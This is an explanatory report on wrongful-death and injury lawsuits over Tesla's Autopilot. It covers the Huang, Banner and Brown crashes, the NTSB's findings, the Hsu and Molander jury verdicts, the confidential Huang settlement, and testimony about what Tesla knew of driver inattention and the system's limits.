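# Wrongful-death lawsuits over Tesla Autopilot, including the Walter Huang case

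## The crashes that killed Walter Huang and Jeremy Banner, 2018–2020

Autopilot is the driver-assistance package in Tesla's electric cars. It steers, accelerates and brakes, but requires constant supervision by a human driver. Families of people who died in crashes with Autopilot switched on have sued Tesla for wrongful death. They argue that the system was defective and that Tesla knew its limits and oversold it. Tesla replies that it tells drivers the system requires their attention, and that inattentive drivers caused the crashes. Two California juries sided with Tesla in 2023, and a Florida jury returned a $243 million verdict against it in 2025.

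Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer, died after a crash in Mountain View, California, in March 2018. Jeremy Banner, 50, died a year later when he drove under a truck in Delray Beach, Florida. Their deaths are among those that led to the lawsuits. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates crashes and can recommend changes but not order them, examined both crashes.

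### How Autopilot worked

Autopilot combines two functions, which the NTSB describes in detail in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), its report on Joshua Brown's earlier death near Williston, Florida, in 2016. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds a speed the driver sets, slows for a slower vehicle ahead, and speeds up again once the road is clear. Autosteer keeps the car in its lane and needs visible lane markings. Together they count as Level 2 automation on the six-level scale set by the engineering body SAE International, meaning the car controls both steering and speed while the driver stays responsible for watching the road. Full Self-Driving, a more capable option that Tesla sells separately, also requires supervision.

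Autopilot in these cars monitored the driver's attention by measuring steering torque, the small turning force that even a resting hand applies to the wheel. It did not use a camera to check that the driver was watching. If the system detected no torque for long enough, it displayed a message, then sounded a chime, then a louder one. After a software update in September 2016, a driver above 45 mph could go two minutes without touching the wheel before the first alert, or three minutes when following another vehicle. In Europe, Tesla's cars gave the alert within 15 seconds, according to Insurance Journal's *Safety Board Hits Tesla Autopilot Design, Regulator's 'Misguided' Approach* (2020). The NTSB objected not only to the timing but also to the use of torque to measure attention, because driving is mostly visual and a hand on the wheel gives little indication of where the driver is looking.

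An automated feature's operational design domain is the set of roads and conditions engineers design it for. Tesla's manual restricted Autosteer to highways with entry and exit ramps and no crossing traffic, but the software did not enforce that limit and let drivers engage Autosteer on any road with adequate lane markings.

### What a family has to claim

American product law distinguishes between manufacturing defects, design defects and failure to warn. A manufacturing defect is a flaw that makes one unit differ from its intended design, such as a camera mounted crooked at the factory that causes a single car to drift out of its lane. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, which every unit shares. If every car of a model has software that cannot recognise a truck crossing the road, the complaint is about design, even though the car in the crash worked exactly as its engineers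 intended. Failure to warn is a claim that the maker did not adequately tell users about a product's dangers.

A family that wins receives compensatory damages for its loss. A jury may add punitive damages to punish and deter extreme misconduct. But most of the argument in Autopilot cases is about comparative fault, the division of responsibility among the parties by percentage, which can limit what each must pay. If a jury puts the loss at $10 million and the carmaker's share of fault at 30 percent, the carmaker may owe only $3 million. The driver's actions in the last few seconds before the crash therefore matter a great deal, even when the car clearly went wrong.

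### Mountain View, 23 March 2018

Huang had dropped his son at preschool and was driving his 2017 Model X south on US Highway 101 to work. At the interchange with State Route 85, an exit ramp leaves the highway on the left. A paved wedge called the gore area separates the ramp from the main lanes and ends at a concrete barrier.

Huang used Autopilot four times in the 32-minute trip, the last time for a continuous 18 minutes and 55 seconds, according to the preliminary findings in Electrek's *NTSB releases preliminary report on fatal Tesla crash on Autopilot* (2018). During that last period, the car gave two visual alerts and one audible alert to put his hands on the wheel, all more than 15 minutes before the crash. In the minute before the crash, it detected his hands on the wheel three times, for a total of 34 seconds.

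ISHN, a workplace-safety magazine, published investigators' reconstruction of the last ten seconds before the crash, which was based on data from a memory card in the car. Huang had set the cruise control to 75 mph, but the Model X was following another vehicle at 64 to 66 mph, about 83 feet behind it. At 5.9 seconds before impact, about 560 feet from the barrier, Autosteer began steering left toward the gore. (The preliminary report had put this at seven seconds.) The system detected no hands on the wheel then or afterwards. At 3.9 seconds, it no longer detected a vehicle ahead, so the cruise control accelerated from 61.9 mph toward the set speed. The forward collision warning did not sound, and the automatic emergency brakes did not engage. Huang did not brake or steer, and the car struck the end of the barrier at 70.8 mph.

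Faded paint on the left-hand lane line may have caused Autosteer to leave the lane. NTSB staff could not say for sure because the crash had wrecked the computer that might have held the video, according to a report on the Board's hearing in The Almanac, a local newspaper. The Board concluded more generally that the software that processed the camera images could not reliably keep the car in the correct lane.

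The barrier had a crash attenuator, a cushion that crumples to absorb an impact, but another car had crushed it 11 days earlier and nobody had repaired it. Investigators concluded that Huang would probably have survived if the cushion had been intact. Bystanders pulled him out before the battery fire engulfed the car, and he died in hospital.

Huang's knowledge of the problem at this spot became central to the dispute. Days before the crash, Autopilot had steered toward the same gore and he had corrected it, and he told relatives that this had happened there several times, according to The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* (2020). Tesla could use this history to argue that he understood the risk and took it anyway, while a plaintiff could use it to argue that the fault recurred at one place on a major highway, the kind of road for which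 Tesla intended the system.

A game called Three Kingdoms was active on Huang's iPhone during the trip. The NTSB's investigators noted that most players hold the phone with both hands, but they could not tell from the logs whether Huang was holding it or how actively he was playing, as Shepardson reported in *Safety Probe Finds Tesla Driver Killed in Crash Reported Prior Autopilot Problems*. Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, told the hearing without qualification that Huang was playing the game when the car veered, while the Board's formal finding kept the word "likely".

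### Tesla blames the driver and leaves the investigation

Within days of the crash, in a blog post on 30 March, Tesla wrote that Huang had had about five seconds and 150 metres of clear view of the barrier and had done nothing (Los Angeles Times, 2018). It issued another statement on 10 April, after the family had hired lawyers. *Tesla Blames Driver in Latest Fatal Model X Crash* (Korosec, 2018) reproduces it in full. Tesla said that Huang had told his family Autopilot was unreliable at that exact location but had used it there anyway, and that the crash could only have happened because he was not watching the road "despite the car providing multiple warnings to do so". Tesla also wrote that "the fundamental premise of both moral and legal liability is a broken promise", and argued that it had broken none because it tells drivers to stay alert and hold the wheel every time they engage Autopilot.

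The car warned Huang about having his hands off the wheel 15 minutes before the crash, but it gave no alert as it left the lane and sped up toward the barrier. In the final minute, it failed to detect his hands for a total of 26 seconds. That was not long enough to trigger another hands-off alert, because the software allowed minutes without detecting them.

Tesla lost its place in the investigation because of these statements. The NTSB lets manufacturers join as "parties" and supply technical help, on condition that they release no crash information themselves. Sumwalt reminded Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, of that condition by telephone on 6 April. After the 10 April statement, Sumwalt told Musk on 11 April that Tesla was no longer a party. In its letter confirming the decision, the NTSB (2018) described the statement as "incomplete, analytical in nature", and as speculation about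 the cause. Tesla says it resigned because it would not accept an agreement that kept information from the public for more than a year. Fortune's *The Tesla Autopilot Crash Investigation* (2018) reports both accounts. Huang's family later sued Tesla in a California state court, and the case was settled in 2024.

### Delray Beach, 1 March 2019, and its precedent at Williston

Banner's crash happened much faster. At 6:17 a.m. he was driving a 2018 Model 3 south on US Highway 441, a divided road with driveways and side roads opening onto it. A truck pulling a semitrailer came out of a farm driveway on his right, slowed at the stop sign without stopping, and started across his lanes at about 11 mph, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*.

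*Tesla, Drivers, Regulators All to Blame for Fatal Crash, Says Safety Board* (Insurance Journal, 2020) reports that Banner switched on cruise control 12.3 seconds before impact and Autosteer 2.4 seconds later, and that the car detected no force on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. The full Autopilot combination therefore ran for just under ten seconds. Banner had set the speed at 69 mph, 14 mph over the limit, according to *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner* (Kuntz, 2025), an appeals ruling on the suit brought by his estate. Neither Banner nor the car braked. The Model 3 passed under the trailer, which tore off its roof, and coasted another 1,680 feet.

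Tesla told the NTSB that eight seconds without hands on the wheel was too short a time to trigger a warning, and that the vision system did not consistently detect and track the truck as a threat. It also said it had not designed its collision warning or emergency braking to respond to crossing traffic, or to prevent crashes at high speed.

On 7 May 2016, three years before Banner's crash, Brown's Model S was travelling at 74 mph in a 65 mph zone when a truck turned left across the highway in front of him. The car went under the trailer and lost its roof. It was the first fatal US crash with partial automation in use, and the NTSB's *Partial Automation Investigations* describes Banner's crash as closely resembling it. In both cases the driver was speeding, the truck driver failed to yield, and the automation did not respond to a large object across the car's path.

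Brown's and Banner's conduct differed more than the wreckage suggests. Brown had used Autopilot for 37 of his trip's 41 minutes, and in that time the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven warnings and sounded six chimes. He had up to 10.4 seconds to see the truck. This evidence readily supports a finding of overreliance. Banner's record from the morning of his death covers only ten seconds, so even an alert on the 15-second European schedule would have come too late. Software that blocked Autosteer on roads with cross traffic would have left him steering for himself. The NTSB repeatedly criticized both weak monitoring and unrestricted use, and the second criticism fits Banner's death better.

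### How the NTSB divided the causes

The NTSB issues a statement of probable cause and lists contributing factors, but does not assign percentages. The comparison below sorts the three statements by who or what they concern.

| | Brown, 2016 | Huang, 2018 | Banner, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Probable cause: inattention due to overreliance on automation | Probable cause: no response, due to distraction (likely a phone game) and overreliance on Autopilot | Probable cause: inattention due to overreliance on automation |
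| Tesla | Contributing: a design that permitted long disengagement and use against Tesla's own guidance | Probable cause: Autopilot steered into the gore because of system limitations. Contributing: ineffective monitoring of the driver | Contributing: a design that permitted disengagement, and failure to limit use to suitable conditions |
| Truck driver | Probable cause: failure to yield | No truck involved | Probable cause: failure to yield |
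| Road agencies | None | Contributing to the injuries: the highway patrol did not report the broken cushion, and the state transportation department was slow with repairs | None |
| Federal regulator | None | None in the statement, though the Board criticised it separately | Contributing: no method of verifying that carmakers limit Level 2 systems to suitable conditions |

Huang's case is the only one of the three in which the car's action appears as a probable cause. At Williston and Delray Beach, the automation failed to respond to another driver's mistake. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* begins its account of the cause at Mountain View with Autopilot "steering the sport utility vehicle into a highway gore area". That is a better starting point for a plaintiff arguing design defect, but the evidence that Huang was using his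 phone made the case hard.

The regulator in the last row is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which, unlike the NTSB, sets binding rules for vehicles. It had also investigated Brown's crash and closed the file in January 2017 without identifying a defect. It reasoned in part that none of the companies it surveyed had designed their emergency braking, through the 2016 model year, to handle crossing traffic. Less than nine months later, the NTSB found that Autopilot's design had contributed to Brown's death. The agencies were asking different questions, so each side had an official finding to cite.

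### What the NTSB asked of Tesla

In September 2017, after the Williston crash, the NTSB asked Tesla and five other makers of Level 2 systems to add safeguards that limit the automation to the conditions they designed it for, and to find a more effective way to sense whether drivers are engaged and alert those who are not. The five other companies answered within the Board's 90-day limit and said they would comply. Tesla did not answer. "It has been 881 days," Sumwalt told the February 2020 hearing on Huang's death, and the Board changed the status of both requests to "Open—Unacceptable Response".

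Despite its silence, Tesla did take some action. It shortened the alert times in 2016, before the Board's requests, and again after Huang's death. In a December 2019 letter to Senator Edward Markey, it called driver attentiveness a cornerstone of its development work and supplied data indicating that customers using Autopilot crashed less. But by the 2020 hearing, it had neither restricted Autopilot to suitable roads nor replaced the steering wheel as its way of measuring driver attention. The Board had asked for both changes about a year and a half before Banner died.

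The Board then called NHTSA's approach of waiting for problems to occur "misguided." It asked the agency to evaluate whether Autopilot's limits and foreseeable misuse posed an unreasonable risk. NHTSA replied that it would review the recommendations and that every vehicle on sale required a human in control at all times.

### Why juries do not hear the probable cause

Neither side can use these findings in the lawsuits. Section 1154(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code forbids using any part of an NTSB accident report, as evidence or otherwise, in a suit for damages over a matter the report mentions. This prevents a family from reading the jury the passage on Tesla's ineffective monitoring, and Tesla from reading it the passage on the phone game.

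The rule follows from how the Board works. Its investigations have no adverse parties and are not meant to determine anyone's rights or liabilities, so a finding of "probable cause" is a judgment about preventing future crashes and does not establish legal fault. Manufacturers also participate in investigations as parties, as Tesla briefly did, and they might be less forthcoming if the resulting report could be used against them in court.

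Lawyers dispute which NTSB material the bar covers. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 835.2 Definitions* (2011) applies it to the "Board accident report", which contains the Board's determinations, and defines the investigator's "factual accident report" separately. However, a court may exclude material even if a party calls it factual. In Olympic Air v. Helicopter Technology, a case over helicopter parts, one side argued that factual information from an NTSB investigation was admissible. A federal court in Washington state still struck the report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*. It is safer for a plaintiff to prove the same events independently, using the car's logs, Tesla's internal documents and experts who have done their own analysis. Tesla holds much of that material.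 When the NTSB examined Brown's car, it had to use Tesla's proprietary software to retrieve and interpret the data, because no commercial tool could read it.

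## Two California verdicts for Tesla and the Huang settlement, 2019–2024

Walter Huang's widow, Sz Hua Huang, sued Tesla in California state court in Santa Clara County on 26 April 2019, together with their two children and his parents. They also sued the State of California, whose transportation department, Caltrans, maintains the highway. Over the next five years, while the case awaited trial, juries in Los Angeles and Riverside decided two other Autopilot cases in Tesla's favour. Tesla then settled with the Huangs just before jury selection.

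### The Huang family's claims

*Complaint for Damages* (2019), by Fong, Bhatt, Kelly and colleagues, contains six claims. The family's lawyers accused Tesla of negligence in designing, marketing and selling the car. They also claimed strict liability, under which a maker is responsible for a defective product even if it took care. For that claim they relied on one of California's tests for a design defect, which is whether a product performs as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect. In a separate negligence claim, they alleged that after the sale Tesla knew or should have known that the Model X could leave its lane and hit fixed objects, and that it should have recalled the car or warned owners.

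The family's main criticism of the design was that the car had no effective automatic emergency braking. They pointed out that Subaru, Mazda, Chrysler, Mitsubishi and Honda had offered such braking on much cheaper vehicles by the 2015 model year. The Model X also had automatic emergency braking, but it did not engage. For the comparison to support their case, the family would have had to show that another maker's system could have stopped for a concrete barrier at 70 mph.

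The lawyers also alleged that Tesla's advertising had led Huang to believe Autopilot would stay in its lane and not accelerate into a fixed object. His earlier complaints to relatives about this spot made this claim harder to argue.

Two claims against the State concerned Caltrans's failure to repair the crushed cushion in front of the barrier. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the driver in the earlier crash, which crushed the cushion, had hit it in a Toyota Prius at more than 75 mph and survived without major injuries, which gave the family a good comparison. The sixth claim, against both defendants, sought the cost of Huang's medical care before he died.

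In its answer of 8 July 2019, Tesla denied every allegation and pleaded, among other defences, that Huang was himself at fault, had knowingly accepted the risk and had misused the car. The answer did not mention his phone, but distraction became the core of Tesla's case. By the eve of trial the family accepted that he had been distracted, according to Goldman in *Tesla settles with Apple engineer's family*. They argued that Tesla was still at fault because it had marketed Autopilot as self-driving software.

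### Hsu v. Tesla, April 2023

The lawsuit believed to be the first over Autopilot to go to trial was about injuries rather than a death. In 2019 Justine Hsu was using Autopilot in stop-and-go traffic in Arcadia, near Los Angeles, when her Model S swerved into the concrete median of a city street. It was travelling at 20 to 30 mph, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla Wins First Trial Involving "Autopilot," but More Serious Cases Loom* (2023). The airbag fractured her jaw, knocked out teeth and damaged nerves in her face.

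Hsu sued in 2020 for negligence, fraud and breach of contract, as Nayak and Schneider reported in *Driver who claimed Tesla's Autopilot caused a crash* (2023). She alleged design defects in both Autopilot and the airbag and sought more than $3 million, according to KSL's *Tesla wins bellwether trial over Autopilot car crash*. Tesla replied that she had used Autopilot on city streets although the manual warned against it. CleanTechnica's *California Jury Exonerates Tesla In Autopilot Crash* (2023) reports that Hsu testified the car prompted her to take over only about one second before the crash. At her speed, the car would have travelled 30 to 45 feet in that time.

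On 21 April 2023 the jury awarded her nothing. It found that Autopilot had performed as safely as a consumer would expect, that the airbag had performed safely, and that Tesla had not intentionally withheld facts from her. It also cleared the airbag's manufacturer.

Several jurors told Reuters afterwards that Tesla had clearly warned that the software did not drive the car by itself, and they blamed the driver's distraction. Those warnings probably hurt Hsu's case both by giving the jury a reason to fault her and by lowering what an ordinary consumer could expect of the system, which is what the design test measures. Marquette Law School considered it clear that Autopilot had malfunctioned, since a car should not suddenly swerve off the road, but the malfunction alone was not enough for her to win.

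Lawyers treated Hsu's trial as a bellwether, an early case that suggests how other juries may react. It did not bind later juries, and its facts favored Tesla. Huang had been driving on the kind of highway for which Tesla intended Autosteer, so Tesla could not make the same argument about the manual against his family.

### Molander v. Tesla, October 2023

The second trial was the first in the United States over a death that plaintiffs attributed to Autopilot. Micah Lee, 37, bought a Model 3 in May 2019 and paid another $6,000 for Full Self-Driving. On the night of 29 June he was driving home from dinner in Anaheim with his partner, Lindsay Molander, and her eight-year-old son, Parker Austin. On Interstate 215 the car turned sharply right, left the freeway, hit a palm tree head-on and caught fire. Lee died in hospital on 8 July. Molander suffered a brain injury and broken bones in her face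 and neck. The crash shattered her son's spine and left him with severe abdominal injuries.

This account comes from *Plaintiffs' and Cross-Complainant's Trial Brief*, by the plaintiffs' lawyers, Michaels, Baidas and Sauber (2023). Molander and her son sued Tesla, and the estate of Lee, the driver who died, claimed his medical and funeral costs. Tesla filed a claim against the estate so that, if Tesla lost, the estate would have to pay part of the damages. The plaintiffs asked the jury for $400 million plus punitive damages.

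In Huang's case the car's data showed that Autopilot was on. Here the two sides disagreed even about that. Tesla said the fire had made the data irretrievable, but an event data recorder had kept the last five seconds before impact. From this record the plaintiffs' lawyers argued that software had been driving:

- The car held about 73 mph although Lee was not pressing the accelerator.
- The steering angle was steadier than a human hand would keep it.
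- The car followed an even path, without swerving, until the sudden turn, which left Lee about 1.3 seconds to react.

Molander was also to testify that Lee had engaged Autopilot that night. A steady speed with no foot on the pedal shows that Traffic-Aware Cruise Control was on, but not that software was steering, because a driver can use the cruise control without Autosteer. To show that Autosteer was on, the plaintiffs depended on the steering record and Molander's memory.

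The steering wheel had moved about 40 degrees, which experts for both sides described as severe. Jonathan Michaels, for the plaintiffs, told jurors that no driver could have turned it that far, and he cited a 2017 internal Tesla safety analysis about excessive steering commands. Tesla's lawyer, Michael Carey, told them that only Lee or somebody else in the car could have done so, as Nayak reported in *Tesla convinces jury its Autopilot wasn't at fault in first lawsuit* (2023).

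Tesla blamed "classic human error" and pointed to alcohol. Its lawyers played recorded testimony in which Molander recalled Lee having a drink at dinner. Electrek reported that Lee's blood alcohol level was 0.05 percent, below California's legal limit of 0.08. This gave Tesla's explanation little support but did not rule it out, since a driver under the limit can still be impaired.

The jury found for Tesla by nine votes to three on 31 October 2023, its fourth day of deliberations. Nine votes is the minimum for a civil jury verdict in California.

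### Why the Molander verdict left the design open

According to Fasken's *The Verdict Is In*, the jurors answered "no" when asked "Was there a manufacturing defect in the Autopilot system" of Lee's Model 3. A juror could have given that answer and still believed the car was dangerous. If Autopilot's software would have steered any Model 3 off the road in the same conditions, Lee's car could have matched its intended design and so had no manufacturing defect.

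The plaintiffs had meant to argue both design and manufacturing defects. Three days before the trial date, Michaels and colleagues still listed a design claim and called it a textbook case for the consumer-expectations test, because nobody expects a car to turn off a freeway into a tree. But Carrier Management and Automotive Dive both report that the jury considered only the manufacturing claim.

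That left the plaintiffs with their weaker theory. They conceded in the brief that nobody could know exactly what had gone wrong in Lee's car, but argued that this did not matter, because California also recognises a manufacturing defect when a product departs from its maker's intended result, and Tesla did not intend the car to hit a tree. Read that broadly, the definition would cover almost any malfunction. The 2017 safety analysis also fitted the claim poorly, because a steering problem that Tesla had studied two years before the crash would more likely affect many cars than Lee's alone. Matthew Wansley, a law professor and former general counsel of a self-driving company, told Reuters that he would have found the question confusing as a juror.

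The verdict does not show whether the jurors thought that Autopilot was off, that Lee turned the wheel, or that the plaintiffs had not proved their account. Carey told the Daily Journal that the evidence had also shown the design to be "robust, safe" (*Tesla wins defense verdict in nation's 1st Autopilot wrongful death trial*, 2023), but the jury made no such finding. There appears to be no public report of an appeal.

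Commentators nonetheless saw a pattern in the two verdicts. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, said that juries still saw the person in the driver's seat as ultimately responsible. This fits what the Hsu jurors said about their decision, but it is more speculative for Molander, where the jury never had to decide whether Lee was at fault.

### Musk's recorded statements

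In the Huang case, the marketing claim rested partly on Elon Musk's public statements. At a conference in 2016, he called autonomous driving "basically a solved problem" and said a Model S or Model X could already drive more safely than a person. Tesla's lawyers wrote that they could not "admit or deny the authenticity" of recordings of such remarks, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's Attorneys Claim Deepfake Defense in Tesla Autopilot Case*.

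The family therefore asked to question Musk under oath. Tesla objected that he could not recall the details of the statements and that, like many public figures, he was the subject of many "deepfakes", fabricated videos and audio recordings of things he had never said or done. In effect, Tesla argued only that the recordings might be fake.

Judge Evette Pennypacker rejected Tesla's argument on 26 April 2023, five days after the Hsu verdict, and called it "deeply troubling". She wrote that it would let famous people say whatever they liked in public and then avoid responsibility because a recording of them might be fake. She was unwilling "to set such a precedent" (quoted in Willison, 2023).

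Her order was tentative. California judges issue tentative rulings before final ones and seldom change them much, according to Jalopnik's *Elon Musk's Statements on Tesla's Self-Driving Capabilities Might Be Deepfakes*. The order called for a three-hour deposition (questioning under oath before trial), according to The Drive (2023). Tesla had proposed that Musk answer in writing. The judge refused, noting that the lawyers had already tried that without success, but she let him testify by video from home, Fortune (2023) reported. It is unclear whether he ever did.

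The order drew attention well beyond car litigation. Michigan Public (2023) linked it to a warning by law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron that people who know how easy fakes are to make will start to doubt real recordings. The order was of limited help to the Huangs, because even if Musk had confirmed every remark, they would still have had to persuade a jury that such claims had influenced how Huang used his car.

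### The settlement of 8 April 2024

Press reports disagree about when the trial was to begin. Goldman writes that jury selection was due on Monday 8 April, while Fortune's *Tesla settles wrongful death lawsuit brought by family of Apple engineer* puts the start of the trial a day later. Tesla's court papers give the trial date as 18 March, which the court had set months before, but that date passed without a jury. Minutes of the Santa Clara County Superior Court (2024) record 8 April as the fourth day of hearings before the trial judge, Lori Pegg, with no jury present. Most likely, the judge was still dealing with preliminary matters and jury selection was to start that day or the next.

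At 10:20 that morning Tesla filed a motion to keep the amount of a settlement secret. In California, a defendant that settles can ask the judge to find that it did so in good faith. That finding protects it from later claims by the other defendants for a share of what they have to pay. Caltrans, which was still a defendant, had said it would oppose the finding, so Tesla had to tell the judge how much it was paying.

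In the motion, Tesla (2024) asked the court to seal "a single declaration containing a single number". Both sides had agreed to confidentiality, and Tesla's lawyer, Thomas Branigan, declared that it had been essential to Tesla's willingness to settle. Tesla also cited the privacy of the two children and argued that other claimants or their lawyers might see the amount as evidence of its potential liability, which could make later cases harder to settle. Caltrans did not oppose secrecy, and the amount has not become public.

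Several things could have made a settlement attractive to Tesla. Current and former Tesla engineers would have testified at the trial. Three days before the settlement, Musk had promised to unveil a robotaxi that August. In December 2023, after both verdicts, Tesla had updated the software of about two million cars because NHTSA found that Autopilot did too little to prevent misuse. Smith, an outsider to the case, told Bloomberg in *Tesla Settles Over Fatal Autopilot Crash on Eve of Trial* (2024) that he suspected Tesla preferred a public settlement to a possible loss in court, which is a reasonable guess.

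### Was it Tesla's first Autopilot settlement?

The Huang settlement can be described as the first publicly known settlement in a suit over a death involving Autopilot, though there may have been earlier ones that were never made public. Axios' *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot crash lawsuit* reported more broadly that it appeared to be the first time Tesla had settled a case about its driver-assistance software. But in June 2018 a federal judge in San Jose gave preliminary approval to a class settlement between Tesla and plaintiffs led by Dean Sheikh (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Preliminary Approval Order*, 2018). Those plaintiffs were owners who had paid extra for Enhanced Autopilot and complained about it, and their suit did not concern a fatal crash.

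The Huang settlement marked a change in how Tesla was willing to end such cases. In May 2022, Musk had written that Tesla would "never surrender/settle an unjust case against us". Smith thought other plaintiffs' lawyers would now conclude that Tesla might settle with them too.

The confidential Huang settlement proves little about the crash itself. No judge or jury in the case found Autopilot defective, and a company may settle to avoid legal costs, bad publicity or a small risk of an enormous verdict. The amount would have given some indication of how Tesla rated its chances, but Tesla asked the court to seal it. The settlement does show that, after two wins, Tesla still preferred paying an agreed sum to putting this case before a jury.

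### The trial that went ahead without Tesla

The Huangs' claim against the State continued after Tesla left the case. Jurors heard closing arguments and began deliberating on 22 May 2024, the thirtieth day of proceedings in Santa Clara County Superior Court. California makes each defendant pay only its own percentage of damages for grief and other noneconomic losses, so Caltrans, the state transportation department, stood to gain from any blame the jury placed on Tesla or Huang.

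The Santa Clara County Superior Court's *Special Verdict Form* (2024) would have required jurors who got far enough through its questions to decide whether the Model X performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect, whether its design was a substantial factor in Huang's death, and how to divide fault among Caltrans, Tesla and Huang.

The jurors appear to have stopped well before that. On the form, filed on 28 May, they seem to have answered "no" to the third question, whether Caltrans had known of the dangerous condition long enough to protect drivers from it. That answer would fit the NTSB's finding that the highway patrol had not reported the broken cushion. It also ended the jurors' work under the form's instructions, and they appear to have left the questions about Tesla's design blank.

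## Evidence of what Tesla knew, and the Banner rulings, 2023–2025

The Huang case settled before a jury could hear the family's evidence against Tesla, but reporters had already seen much of it in deposition transcripts and court filings. Most of it concerns what Tesla knew before the crashes. In an ordinary negligence claim, a carmaker may have to design against misuse it can foresee, the law professor Matthew Wansley told Reuters. A family seeking punitive damages has to prove more, roughly that the company knew of a grave danger and continued anyway. In Jeremy Banner's case, two Florida courts disagreed about whether the evidence could meet that higher standard.

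### Drivers who stopped watching the road

On 25 March 2016, six weeks before Joshua Brown's death, Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, tried Autopilot in a Model X. He emailed his impressions to Sterling Anderson, who ran automated driving, and copied Elon Musk. McNeill wrote that the system had performed perfectly and that he had grown so comfortable with it that he missed exits "because I was immersed in emails or calls". He added that this was "not a recommended use". Andrew McDevitt, a lawyer for the Huangs, read parts of the email aloud while questioning a Tesla witness, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2024).

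The email describes one man's drive, and Reuters could not determine whether Anderson or Musk had read it. Musk's remarks are better evidence of what the company's leadership knew. After a fatal crash in 2016, he told a news conference that Autopilot accidents were "far more likely for expert users" than for beginners, and said that drivers would ignore up to ten warnings an hour. In the Huang case, Tesla argued that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash. Richard Cupp, a law professor at Pepperdine, thought Tesla might also counter the email by arguing that Huang had deliberately misused the system.

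The Huangs' lawyers then asked whether Tesla had studied how fast drivers can take back control when Autopilot makes a mistake. The employee whom Tesla had designated as most qualified to testify about Autopilot replied, "I'm not aware of any research specifically" from before the 2018 crash. Christopher Monk, a driver-distraction specialist whom Tesla had hired as an expert witness, could not name anyone Tesla had consulted while designing the system who was an expert on how people interact with automation. This testimony does not prove that Tesla had no such study, but Tesla had picked the employee to speak on this subject and had good reason to produce a study if it had one.

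The same employee testified that Tesla had considered monitoring drivers with cameras before Huang's crash but did not introduce this until May 2021. Ashok Elluswamy, the director of Autopilot software, conceded in a July 2022 deposition that drivers could use the steering wheel to "fool the system" into treating them as attentive. He saw no safety issue so long as drivers were paying attention, according to Claims Journal (2023). This is a weak answer because the monitoring is meant for drivers who are not paying attention. Musk resisted better monitoring for a different reason, saying in 2019 that it would soon be moot because Tesla's cars would drive more safely without human intervention.

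### The 2017 analysis of steering errors

The internal safety analysis from the Molander trial identified a software fault, an "incorrect steering command" involving an "excessive" steering-wheel angle. "They predicted this was going to happen," the plaintiffs' lawyer, Jonathan Michaels, told the jury in closing arguments, Insurance Journal reported. He said that Tesla had also drawn up a protocol for dealing with customers who experienced the problem, and had told employees to accept no responsibility for it.

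Michael Carey, for Tesla, replied that the analysis did not identify a defect and was meant to help the company address anything that could theoretically go wrong. Tesla had afterwards built a system that stops Autopilot from making a turn like the one in the crash, which Carey called "a brick wall standing in the way of plaintiffs' claim". He also said that no other Tesla had behaved like the car in the crash. The Daily Journal's *Human steering caused deadly crash, Tesla expert says* (2023) reports that the company's last expert witness testified that he could not get Autosteer to exceed its limits on steering angle and steering speed in many driving tests. Those tests support Tesla, although they might not reveal a rare software fault.

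Carey had a fair point about the document, since engineers list possible failures so that they can design against them, and a company that never made such lists would look worse in court. A less dramatic passage, reported by Carrier Management, may be more useful to plaintiffs. It stated that an unexpected steering input at high speed requires a driver who "is ready to take over control and can quickly apply the brake". Tesla was therefore relying on drivers to react quickly, though its own witnesses' testimony suggests it had never measured how quickly they do.

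### The staged video

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a Model X driving itself through streets and traffic. It opened with the statement that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". Musk promoted it on Twitter with the words "Tesla drives itself".

Elluswamy told McDevitt, who questioned him for the Huang case, that Tesla had made the video after Musk asked for a demonstration. The car used 3D maps to follow a predetermined route from a house in Menlo Park to Tesla's headquarters in Palo Alto. In test runs, drivers had to take over, and one car hit a fence in Tesla's parking lot while parking itself. When McDevitt asked whether the video showed how Autopilot performed in cars then on sale, Elluswamy answered, "It does not." He said the video was meant to portray "what was possible to build into the system".

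This is strong evidence that Tesla knew the video did not represent its product, but weaker evidence about any particular crash, because a family would still have to connect the video to what the driver believed. Tesla disputes that its customers were misled. At the Molander trial, one of its engineers, Eloy Rubio Blanco, testified that he did not think Tesla drivers believed their cars were autonomous, Carrier Management (2023) reported.

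In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7 percent) thought the car could drive itself. The figures appear in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Judge Beth Bloom's ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida in a suit over another 2019 death, in Key Largo. Rubio Blanco was right about most drivers, but it is a serious safety problem when 7 percent make a mistake of this kind.

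Musk also claimed in October 2016 that Teslas on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. At the Key Largo trial in July 2025, a Tesla engineer admitted that the company had not kept Autopilot crash records before 2018, according to Electrek's *Tesla engineer admits Tesla didn't maintain Autopilot crash records*. It is hard to see what crash data could have supported Musk's claim.

### Crossing trucks

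The evidence most directly relevant to Banner's death came from Tesla engineers. Chris Payne testified in 2021 that although the company knew cars might meet cross traffic, "the Autopilot at the time was not designed to detect that". Nicklas Gustafsson gave a similar account in a deposition the same year. Their testimony and that of other engineers indicated that Tesla made no changes to account for crossing traffic in the nearly three years between Brown's crash and Banner's, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Failed to Fix Autopilot After Fatal Crash, Engineers Say* (2023).

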